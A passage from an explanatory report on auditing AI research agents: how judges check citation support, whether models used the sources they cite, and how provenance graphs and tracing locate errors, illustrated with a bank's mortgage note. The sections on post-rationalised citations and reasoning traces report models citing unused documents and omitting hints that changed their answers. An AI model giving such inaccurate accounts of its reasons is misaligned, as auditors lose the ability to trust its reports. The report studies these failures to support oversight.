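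A good report can also have almost no usable citations. *DREAM* (2026) tested three open-source research agents in February 2026. Smolagents Open Deep Research, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had the best overall scores for factuality and writing but scored under 5 out of 100 for citation integrity. It rarely tied claims to specific sources, so readers would have to find the evidence themselves.

Newer models are much better at supplying quotes that readers can check. In September 2026, *Verifiable by Construction* reported that 98% of Claude Opus 5's clinical claims, and all of Gemini 3.8 Flash's, came with a quote that appears word for word in the source. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figure was between 34% and 63%, depending on the matching rule. A verbatim quote shows that the passage wasn't invented and helps the reader find it in the source, but these percentages don't measure whether the passage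 supports the claim. None of the tests in this section covers the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in November 2026, which may well do better.

### How researchers validate automatic judges

All these support scores depend on a judge that can be wrong. The standard way to validate a judge is to have people label a sample of citations and compare their labels with the judge's. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) did this thoroughly, with three people labelling 200 samples for each of five classification tasks. The judge's agreement with their majority, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was between 0.79 and 0.88. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their fact-checking judge on only 50 to 100 manual reviews.

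Judges score lower on harder material. Leung and colleagues built a test of 624 citations, many of them deliberately misleading, and a person reviewed every label. Only 18% of the citations supported their claims. Eight judges scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on F1, a measure that falls both when a judge accepts bad citations and when it rejects good ones. Their kappa was between 0.58 and 0.70. The differences between judges were within the margin of error, so the most expensive model had no clear advantage. But judges with similar F1 scores made different kinds of mistakes. A hospital should worry more about a judge that accepts bad citations than about one that rejects good ones, which mostly wastes staff time.

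People also disagree. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators labeled 49 claims and agreed on 88% of them. Three AI judges agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with the other on 80% to 90%. Much of this difference came from overstated claims, which GPT-5.2 rejected and the more lenient annotator accepted.

Different judges can give very different scores to the same text. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five judges on identical answers from research agents. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from 3% to 18%. The judges mostly agreed on which citations were good, but agreement between pairs of judges on which to flag was only 0.27 to 0.30 out of 1.

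In their tests against human labels on 208 scientific claims, a small specialised model called AttrScore-3B accepted 90% of the good citations, but also 46% of the bad ones. A stricter judge based on a model called DeBERTa rejected 97% of the bad citations, but also 75% of the good ones. If 100 out of 1,000 citations were bad, a judge with AttrScore-3B's error rates would flag 144 citations, and one with the DeBERTa judge's error rates would flag 772.

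The same problem affects *DRACO*, whose scores cover the whole report as well as its citations. Perplexity's best system scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 as judge in its September 2026 system card because Gemini 3 Pro is no longer available. It warns that the choice of judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, but says the ranking of systems stays the same. That is true of the top four systems in Perplexity's results, but not of those lower down. Claude Opus 4.5 is five points behind OpenAI's o3 research agent when Gemini is the judge and nine points ahead when the judge is another Claude model. Steel.dev's leaderboard, *DRACO* (2026), lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 80.4% under one judge and 58.8% under another, although different companies ran those tests and other settings may also have differed.

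### Where the judges err

Automatic judges often make mistakes when a source only partly supports a claim. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers and an AI judge assessed the same 80 claims and agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge rated the claim as fully supported and the researcher did not. In the study of multimodal search, however, GPT-5.2 was stricter than people. Because automatic judges can be more lenient or stricter than people, an organisation has to test its own judge against human assessments.

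Small changes of wording can reverse a sentence's meaning. "The applicant missed no payments" shares nearly all its words with "the applicant missed two payments", and Goo and colleagues point out that a search method based on matching words cannot tell support from contradiction. Language models do better, but when *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) tested eight of them on nine types of citation error, their mistakes were concentrated in the types that require understanding the text's meaning. Letting the models reason before answering helped most with those types.

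When software converts a PDF to plain text, a number in a table can end up beside the wrong heading. Under the instructions in *CompareDR*, an unverified table from a PDF is therefore not enough on its own to establish exact arithmetic. The bank should treat a scanned payslip with the same caution.

In a long document, the judge first has to find the right passage. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking references in scientific manuscripts, measured how this affects accuracy. GPT-5.6 Terra gave the right verdict on 73% of 100 test claims when it received the relevant passages, but on 64% when it received the top three passages from the tool's own search. Some judges read only part of the document. The relevance check by Onweller and colleagues uses only the first 5,000 characters of a web page, about two printed pages.

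### Working with an imperfect judge

Goo and colleagues propose a way to limit how many bad citations get past a judge. The judge gives each citation a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the source is to support the statement. People label a set of citations in advance, and the software takes the n citations that they found unsupported and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. For a tolerance α, the threshold is the score in position k, where

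k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The software then flags every new citation that scores at or below the threshold.

Suppose people have found 99 bad citations and the bank will tolerate missing 10% of bad ones. Then k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th lowest score. A new bad citation is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking, and the software flags it in 90 of them. The chance of catching it is therefore at least 90%, however poor the judge is. But with a poor judge, the threshold has to be so high that the software also flags many good citations.

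The calculation assumes that new bad citations resemble the labelled ones. A bank that borrowed a threshold from scientific papers would have no guarantee that this holds for mortgage notes, and would need to label citations from its own files. A 10% miss rate is also too high for a mortgage refusal if the software is the only check. The software is better used to decide what people read first, because it is quick. *RefVerifier* extracted the claims and reached its verdicts in at most 6.3 minutes per paper.

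### What a perfect score leaves open

A note can be wrong even when every source supports its statement. If the agent relies on the mixed-up credit file or an outdated lending policy, it can still score 100% for both recall and precision. A reviewer has to judge the source itself by asking who produced it, when, and whether it concerns the right person. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (August 2026), no current benchmark follows the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

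Support scores also don't measure what an output leaves out. Suppose the applicant's file contains a letter in which a lender admits that it recorded a missed payment by mistake. A note that cites the credit report but omits the letter loses no points. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) observe in *DRBench Pro* that factuality checks cannot penalise omitted knowledge. They measured omissions directly by using Wikipedia to build hidden lists of facts that a report on each topic could be expected to cover. In October 2026 the best of 16 agents, Claude Opus 5, reached 57% coverage. Not all of the missing 43% were serious gaps, because a report doesn't need every fact that Wikipedia links to its topic.

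Omissions do the most harm when they all favour one side, and some evidence suggests that models lean towards agreement. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) had GPT-5.1 rewrite sentences in which scientists had cited other work. The share of sentences that contrasted with the cited work fell from 26% to 18%, and the share that used it as support rose from 37% to 55%, as judged by the majority vote of three human annotators. The sample was only 77 sentences, but a reviewer of a high-stakes output should still search for evidence against the conclusion as well as open the sources cited for it, which in the bank means reading the rest of the applicant's file.

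A score also applies only to the sources as they were on the day of the check. In the study by Rao and colleagues, about 7% of the addresses that OpenAI's research agent cited led to pages that had once existed but no longer opened. Other pages stay up, but their content changes. If an applicant appeals a year later, the officer can repeat the check only if the bank kept copies of the sources. Even if the bank kept every copy and the sources support every statement, the model may have written the note without relying on them.

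## Finding out whether the model used the sources it cites

Statement 5 in the mortgage note gives the bank's lending limit as 40% of income and cites the lending policy. The policy supports the statement, but the agent may not have used it. The model could have picked up a 40% limit from its training data, written the sentence from memory, and attached the policy because it matched. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for adding retrieved passages to a model's input.)

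Under one definition, a citation is faithful if the model received the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Checking whether the document supports the statement can't establish the causal effect, because the statement may read the same whether or not the document influenced it.

### When support is enough

A loan officer who wants to know whether a statement is true only needs to check whether the cited source supports it. If the policy sets a 40% limit, the officer doesn't need to know where the model got the number.

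An investigator needs to know what the agent relied on, both to explain what it wrote and to fix errors, because correcting a document helps only if the agent uses it. Suppose two agents write that the bank's limit is 40%, one relying on the policy and the other on memory. Their notes are the same, and both get perfect support scores. If the bank then raises the limit to 45% and replaces the document in its library, the first agent will change its notes, while the second will keep writing 40%.

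A model can also base a statement on a source that doesn't support it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that misinterprets a passage. A search for passages that influenced the statement should find the misread one, even though a search for supporting passages may find nothing. If the mortgage agent mistook two credit enquiries for two missed payments, the investigator needs to see the line about enquiries.

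### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model attaches citations by matching words. They used Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents, and real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase from the answer, typically two to four tokens, and add it to the end of another document.
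3. The model answers the question again with the altered document among its passages.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for that phrase.

A bare phrase such as "Emperor penguin" gives a reader no information, so a model that cites it is probably matching words. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

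The experiment didn't measure how often the model would have cited the same document without the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added this control and subtracted it:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

In their version, the model must end every sentence with exactly one citation. Software picks the four consecutive words of a sentence that contain the most characters, adds them to a passage the sentence did not cite, and runs the model again. It then finds the new sentence that best matches the old one and checks which passage the new sentence cites.

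The main test plants the four words in a passage that the search returned but the answer did not cite. The control rate is zero by design because removing the words restores the original input. The model always picks its most likely next token, so it would repeat its original answer and citation.

The control matters more for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. When Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the base model cited the altered passage in 79% to 90% of cases. With nothing planted, it cited the same passage in 100% of cases, because the test had selected passages that the model was already citing. When they counted only citations in the matching sentence, the attributable rate was 11% to 20%.

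In one of their cases, they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him that mentions the role. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

The cartoon summary shares four words with the claim, but those words do not make a complete claim and the text around them is about something else. A strict support check should therefore fail this citation. Khan and Bhuyan argue that a reader who opens the summary will be reassured to find the claim's wording there, but a careful reader would not be. The case shows that four matching words can be enough for a model to cite a document. It does not prove that the original citation was unfaithful, because the model may well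 have used the passage about Ledger the first time.

### Training on correct answers did not help

Khan and Bhuyan compared four models. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The other three were search agents that developers had built from it by reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded outputs more likely. The developers mainly rewarded correct final answers. The table gives the share of cited sentences whose citation moved to the altered passage in the main test.

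| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was reliably better than the base model. The only statistically clear difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search's rate was 3 points higher, which is worse. This is to be expected, since the rewards don't penalize an agent for citing the wrong passage when its answer is correct. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about 7 points, so a smaller improvement could have gone unnoticed. The rates also vary too much between question sets for a single figure to describe a model.

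These models are small by current standards. They all received the same five passages, although the three agents had learned to run their own searches, so the result may not hold for agents that choose what to read. Some of the citations may also have moved because the models were following instructions. The prompt told them to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage contained the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this was the reason.

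Evidence from inside a model makes it more plausible that models cite by matching words. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question with a relevant document and then with an irrelevant one. They copied internal values from one run into the other to see which values switched the citation on or off. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. They conclude that a model can produce a citation by a process that runs in parallel with answering. However, they studied only one small model, mostly on short factual questions.

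### Changing a fact in the source

The planting test checks where a citation ends up. To find out whether the answer itself came from the documents, an investigator can change a fact in them and run the model again. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a date or number that appeared in both the answer and the passages with a false one throughout the passages. The model has used the passages if it repeats the false value, and its memory if it repeats the original.

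In one of their examples, the passages gave the year 1866 for the Seljuk Empire, but the model wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of those passages. In another, the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the model repeated this date with a citation. That citation was faithful even though the answer was false.

Abbas and colleagues tested six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify came from the model's memory. In all but the two smallest models, at least 89% of the claims from memory carried a citation. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share of claims from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest, but nobody has tested whether this trend continues in much larger models.

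The result also depends on how far the false value is from the true one. The 7-billion-parameter model relied on memory for 4.6% of claims when the false date was two to five years off, and for 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. Because it is reasonable to reject an absurd date, the lower figure is the better estimate of how often the model ignores its sources in normal use.

The test is easy to get wrong. At first, Abbas and colleagues edited the text of the passages but not their titles, so the model could still read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". When they also edited the titles and dropped questions that contained the value, the same model's rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

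Automatic support checkers did no better than chance at identifying claims the models made from memory. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models picking citations that agree with the answers they give from memory. That explanation fits ordinary use, where memory and document usually agree, but it does not fully account for their experiment. The edited passages no longer contained the values that the models gave from memory, so a good checker should have noticed the mismatch. The checkers were probably weak as well.

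The bank's investigator could apply this test to statement 5 by changing the limit in a copy of the policy from 40% to 42% and running the agent several times. If the notes still give 40%, the agent is not relying on the policy for that figure. Asking the model for the limit without showing it the policy would not be enough, because a model that can produce a value without a source may still use the source when given one. Abbas and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model could produce the value for 220 claims without any passages, yet it followed the edited passages in 191 of them.

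### Removing a source

Another approach is to remove a source and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. *AttriBoT* (2024) gives the simplest version, called leave-one-out:

score of source i = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without source i)

Here R is the response, Q is the question and C is the full set of sources. p(R | Q, C) is the probability that the model generates exactly R when given Q and C. Suppose the response is "40%", and its probability is 0.8 with the lending policy and 0.1 without it. The policy's score is then log 0.8 − log 0.1, or about 2.1 with natural logarithms. A source scores zero if removing it doesn't change the probability of the response.

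Leave-one-out needs one extra run of the model for every source, which takes a lot of compute for long documents. *ContextCite* instead removes random sets of sentences and estimates each sentence's weight from the effects. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

Both methods can fail when two sources contain the same fact. Suppose the agent also received a staff guide that repeats the bank's limit. With invented probabilities, the results might be:

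| Sources the model receives | Probability of "40%" | Fall in log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and guide | 0.80 | none |
| Guide only | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Policy only | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 2.08 |

Leave-one-out gives both documents a score near zero, although the model clearly needs one of them.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this problem in long documents with charts and tables. They took questions that models had answered correctly from pages that state the same fact more than once. When they covered the place the benchmark lists as the source, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct. When they covered every place they had identified, only 20% to 53% stayed correct. So for 41% to 56% of the answers, covering only the listed place would not have shown that the answer depended on a fact in the document.

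The sample included only 25 to 32 such answers for each of four models, but one of the models was GPT-6.1 Sol, so the problem is not confined to small models. It is also likely to affect banks, because repetition was especially common in financial reports. For 14 of 26 questions about these reports, the fact also appeared somewhere the benchmark had not listed.

Covering every copy shows that the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model read. A more elaborate score doesn't solve this. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three agents that give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Leave-one-out gives each agent zero, because the other two still supply the answer. The Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds across every possible order of joining, gives each agent a third of the points.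 That is a fair way to divide credit, but an investigator could not tell from equal shares for the policy and the guide which one the agent used.

Removal also gives misleading results when the model has already learned the fact. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that a passage supporting the answer can then score near zero, as an irrelevant one would, because the model can answer without it. They found that none of the four attribution methods they tested could be adapted to tell the two kinds of passage apart.

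A score can also be low because the statement follows from an earlier one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age may get no source, because the model can work it out from the birth year it has just written. Statement 4 in the mortgage note has the same problem. The income is already in statement 1 when the agent writes that debt would take 45% of it, so removing the application form may change little.

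Finally, these scores require the model's probabilities, and Abbas and colleagues note that closed frontier models do not expose them in the form needed. A bank that uses such a model can still remove a document and see whether the text changes, but this test is cruder.

### The model's written reasoning

Many models now generate a reasoning trace, working text written before the answer. The trace can affect the answer because it becomes part of the model's input. But the answer may also depend on something the trace leaves out, so the trace may be incomplete even though it looks like a direct record of why the model answered as it did.

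Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that points to one possible answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025 tests, it often didn't. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models acknowledged relying on hints less than 20% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites rates as low as 25% for some types of hint, from an Anthropic study of models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

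A model may also acknowledge some kinds of hints more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An auditor who tested it only with harmful hints would greatly overestimate how much its reasoning discloses.

A model's answer can disclose much less than its reasoning trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with six types of hint. The hint appeared in 87.5% of the reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of the answers. The study searched for keywords, so it may have counted some traces that mention a hint without acknowledging its influence. Even so, an auditor who has only the answer is probably missing relevant information.

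A trace can also include a reason that had little effect on the output. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, asked seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to decide legal questions and name the authority they relied on, such as a treaty article or a contract clause. The models named the right authority in 67% to 100% of responses. The researchers then kept the facts the same, swapped the authority for an unrelated one, and checked whether the verdict changed.

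In one test, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe". This changed at most 22% of the models' choices, but the rest of the excerpt may have contained enough information to choose correctly. A test on confidentiality agreements gives stronger evidence. For each model, they selected 12 cases in which the correct verdict differed between the two contract obligations. The models changed their verdicts in only 50% to 67% of these cases, so at least a third of the verdicts stayed the same when they should have changed. The samples are small, but the results show why an auditor should not accept a correctly named rule as proof that the decision depended on it.

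Researchers can also test the reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it, and checking whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* describes such tests on Claude models. If the answer stays the same after someone inserts a serious mistake, it probably did not depend on that step. These tests give stronger evidence than judging whether the reasoning sounds sensible.

### What an auditor can infer

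Suppose the agent's trace for the mortgage note compares the applicant's 45% debt share with the 40% limit and concludes that the bank should decline. The auditor wants to know whether the applicant's postcode also affected the recommendation.

| What the auditor has | What it supports | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| The trace mentions the postcode | The postcode is worth testing as a possible cause | That the postcode changed the recommendation |
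| The trace does not mention the postcode | Very little | That the postcode had no influence |
| The trace names the 40% limit | The model produced a relevant reason, which the auditor can check against the policy | That the recommendation depended on the limit |
| The agent later explains that it used only the debt share | A claim to test | What happened in the original run |

If the auditor asks the agent a week later why it recommended refusal, the answer is weak evidence because it is a new output. The software runs the model on a new text that contains the question and perhaps the old note. The model has no access to the internal calculations of the first run, so it may give the right reason, but it can also generate a plausible one from the note.

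A trace is still useful for finding errors. If it gives the wrong date of birth for the applicant, the auditor has good reason to examine the request to the credit bureau. The auditor can also redo any calculations in the trace.

To test the postcode itself, the auditor can change it in a copy of the application, leave everything else the same, and run the agent many times on each version. If the share of refusals differs by more than chance would explain, the postcode affects the recommendation, whatever explanation the agent gave. If it doesn't, the auditor should check whether another field, such as the name of the local branch, gives the model the same information. The auditor needs the documents, instructions and model version that the agent used at the time, because otherwise neither result would apply to the original decision.

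## Tracing an output back to the steps, versions and people behind it

To re-run the bank's agent under the original conditions, an auditor first has to find out what they were. The mortgage note lists only three document titles. A provenance graph can hold the rest, recording a run as items and steps joined by labelled links that a reader can follow back from a single sentence.

### Items, steps and links

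The standard vocabulary comes from *PROV-DM* (2013), a specification by W3C, which sets technical standards for the web. It describes items (such as a file), steps (such as a search) and "agents", which are the people, organisations or software of any kind that bear some responsibility for those items or steps. Its basic links record that a step used or generated an item, or that one item derives from another.

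A process can use one thing and produce another without the second deriving from the first. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint in the process of making the painting, but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, a model may receive ten passages and draw on only one.

PROV has no link for "this passage supports this statement", because it describes how things came about and never compares their contents. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues therefore extend it to nine link types:

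| Link | Meaning | Example from the mortgage note | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | One item's content, taken as true, justifies a statement or step | Policy passage and statement 5 | Read both |
| Contradicts | The two contents cannot both be true of the same time | A newer policy and statement 5 | Read both |
| Invalidates | A later item with at least equal authority makes an earlier one unusable | A corrected credit report and statement 3 | Read both; compare dates and authority |
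| Derived from | One item's content is a copy, summary or other transformation of another's | Statement 1 and the application form | Compare the contents |
| Triggers | Without the cause, the step would not have happened | Debts listed on the form and the call to the credit bureau | Remove the cause and re-run |
| Depends on | Without the item, the step would have gone differently | The request to the bureau and the name on the form | Change the item and re-run |
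| Uses | The scaffold gave the item to the step | The writing step and the form | Read the log |
| Generates | The step produced the item | The policy search and the passage it returned | Read the log |
| Updates | A new version replaces the old one in the same place | Two editions of the lending policy | Read the log |

A "triggers" link records what made a step happen at all, and a "depends on" link records what affected how it went. Some triggers also appear in the log, for example when the scaffold automatically retries a failed call. The order of steps doesn't establish a link between them. Timestamps may show that the agent searched the policy library just before it called the credit bureau, but that is no evidence that the search led to the call.

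### Following a wrong statement back

The graph for the mortgage note has four steps. The search of the applicant's file generated the application form, the search of the policy library generated a passage from the lending policy, and the call to the credit bureau generated the credit report. The fourth step, the model call that wrote the note, used those three items and the system prompt, and generated the five statements.

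Suppose that the bank raised its lending limit from 40% to 45% of income on 1 October, and that on 20 October the agent wrote that the limit was 40%. An auditor could trace statement 5 as follows:

1. The statement cites the policy passage, which gives a limit of 40%. The passage supports the statement, so the agent did not misread it.
2. The policy search generated the passage. Its query asked for the current limit, so the query was not at fault.
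3. The search used an index, which is a searchable copy of the policy library. The bank built this index on 3 August, and it contains only the old edition.
4. The new edition replaced the old one in the library on 1 October, but nobody rebuilt the index.

The error came from an out-of-date index, so a better model would probably not have prevented it. The auditor had to get the new edition from another source, because the agent never received it and a graph of the run contains only what the run used or produced.

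The bank can also follow the links forwards, from the August index to the notes the agent wrote with it after 1 October. Any of those notes may contain the same error, so the bank can look for other applicants it wrongly refused. The graph of a single run does not show why nobody rebuilt the index, so the auditor also needs records of what people in the bank decided.

### What supports a conclusion and what influenced it

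Wang and colleagues call the full graph the process view. They also define a smaller support view, which keeps only the links that concern content (supports, contradicts, invalidates and derived from).

The postcode test from the previous section shows why an auditor needs both the process view and the support view. If changing the applicant's postcode changes the recommendation, the process view should have a "depends on" link from the writing step to the postcode. The support view has no such link, because a postcode doesn't justify refusing a mortgage. A reader with only the support view would find good evidence for every statement and no sign of the problem. The support view can also have links that the process view lacks, because a letter in the applicant's file can support a statement even if the agent never opened it.

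Different runs can have the same support view. For example, if the bank requires a person to approve each search of an applicant's file, a run with approval and a run without it may produce identical statements from identical documents, so the support view can't show whether anyone approved the search.

Dropping the steps also leaves gaps between items, which the support view fills with "candidate" links. A candidate link means that content could have passed from an item to a statement through the steps of the run, but nobody has yet judged whether the item supports the statement. For example, the application form gets a candidate link to statement 5 because the writing step received the form. In a worked example with 20 links, Wang and colleagues keep seven, drop 13 and add four candidates. One of the four connects the final answer to a memory item that later evidence contradicted. An auditor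 can see from this link that bad information may have reached the answer, but the link doesn't prove that it did.

### Recorded, declared and inferred links

Links that look the same on a diagram can rest on very different evidence. The scaffold may record a link during the run, the model may declare it, or a person or program may infer it afterwards. Wang and colleagues want every link labelled with its origin.

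Recorded links are the easiest to check, because anyone with the log can recover them. They include "uses" and "generates" links, and sometimes "updates" and "triggers" links. But they establish little. For example, a log can prove that the policy passage was in the model's input, but not that it affected the output.

Citations and the reasons given in a model's written reasoning are declared links. A model can cite a document it did not use, so an auditor should check whether a declared link is true.

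"Supports" and "depends on" links can never be established from the log alone. Establishing support requires judging the contents against a standard fixed in advance, and establishing dependence usually requires changing an item and re-running the step. Inferred links therefore vary in strength, and one based on many re-runs deserves more weight than one based on a single verdict from an automatic judge.

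It helps to keep the declared and inferred versions of a link side by side. A reviewer who rejects a declared support link has found a citation error, and one who finds support that the model did not declare has found an attribution gap. Statement 4 in the original note has an attribution gap because it does not cite the credit report.

These differences affect what an organisation should pay for. Wang and colleagues point out that no amount of logging can produce a "depends on" or "supports" link, so a more detailed log does not always help an auditor. They recommend recording each step and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to re-run steps and on a consistent procedure for judging support. Blame must also be inferred, because a log can prove that one agent sent another a message but not that the outcome would have been different without it. Dividing responsibility for harm therefore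 takes further evidence.

### How identifiers carry a trace

The records in a graph must show which of them belong to the same run. The most common format for this comes from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. The spans from one run form a trace and share an identifier. Each span also includes the identifier of its parent, the span of the operation that started it.

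For the mortgage note, the top span would cover the agent's whole run. Its child spans would be two retrieval spans for the searches, a tool span for the call to the credit bureau and a chat span for the model call that wrote the note. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation, the data source and the model's response. They have separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded. In their examples, the requested model is "gpt-4" and the responding model is "gpt-4-0613", a dated version whose name an auditor needs to re-run the note.

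Tracing needs extra care when an agent delegates work, for example when the bank's agent hands the credit check to a specialist sub-agent. Honeycomb, which makes software for displaying traces, recommends that the calling agent create the span for the handover and that the sub-agent create spans for its own work, under its own name. Spans without a name show up as "Unknown". Honeycomb also requires every span in a conversation to carry the same conversation identifier so that its software can group them.

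The chain can break in several places:

- **Content.** By default, spans leave out the system prompt and the messages. The auditor can then see that a search took place but can't read the passage it returned. Which fields a complete log should store is a question in its own right.
- **Provider.** Many hosting services accept requests in OpenAI's format but run other companies' models. OpenTelemetry warns that the provider's name in a span is only the monitoring software's best knowledge and may be wrong.
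- **Home-made labels.** Developers of Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, linked agents to sub-agents with tags of their own. According to Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, every program that displays a trace has to decode these tags for itself. A later change introduced a new tag that none of the existing programs read.
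- **Changes to the format.** The conventions for AI still have the status "Development". Greptime (2026), a database company, lists a new name for the provider field in version 1.37 and the first retrieval span in version 1.40. Version 1.42 then moved the AI definitions to a separate project, as TrueFoundry notes. An auditor who compares traces from different months has to know which version produced each one.

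An agent's memory can also break the chain from an output back to its source. If an agent saved "lending limit: 40%" to its long-term memory in August and read it back in October, the October trace would end at the memory item unless the item recorded its source, date and author. Wang and colleagues found that all the memory systems they surveyed at least partly support tracing what an agent stores and retrieves, but none fully supports handling conflicts between memories or checking memories against evidence. Some security tools track how a memory influences a run, but their results don't last beyond the session.

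The bank can record its request to the credit bureau and the reply, but the search for the right person took place on the bureau's computers. If the bureau doesn't keep an identifier from the request, the auditor may not be able to match its records to the bank's. Companies are also reluctant to share whole logs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that they exchange signed pointers instead. A pointer identifies one event in a company's log and carries a few harmless details, such as a model version. An auditor can then confirm that the two records belong together without seeing the rest of the log.

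### Finding the component that made the mistake

When several agents pass text to one another, an error in the final report could have come from any of them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced such errors in three open-source research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In these systems, searchers extract or summarise web pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that writes the chapters.

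The method checks each agent only against the inputs it received, so an agent that repeats a mistake from those inputs is not at fault. For each sentence, an automatic judge (GPT-5 mini) looks for supporting passages in the inputs. If the passages don't fully support the sentence, the error is a hallucination. If they support it only with the help of passages that had no citation, the agent relied on uncited input. Finally, the judge records an error if the citations the sentence needs are missing or incomplete.

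The method traces an error in the final report by first checking the agent that wrote the report. If that agent made a mistake, the search ends. Otherwise, the method follows the supporting passages to the agents that wrote them and repeats the check until it finds a mistake or reaches an original web page.

Hirsch and colleagues ran the three systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. For most components, they sampled between 110 and 200 sentences. The table compares how often each main component made mistakes with its share of the errors in the final reports:

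| System | Component | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher (summaries) | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |

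In AI-Q, the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator, yet the orchestrator accounted for 84.7% of the errors that readers would see. This is partly because much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. The method may also raise the orchestrator's share, because it searches backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds, so it can miss an earlier mistake behind the same sentence. The figure is therefore better read as the share of errors where the orchestrator, as the last agent, made a mistake, including some it may not have caused alone.

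The systems also made different kinds of errors. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and most of the rest were citation mistakes by the orchestrator. MS-Agent's orchestrator made almost only citation mistakes, and its reports sometimes cited the reporter's internal notes instead of web pages. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit uses a small model, gpt-oss-20b, for every role. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that model strength matters more than system design, but they did not test this by swapping models.

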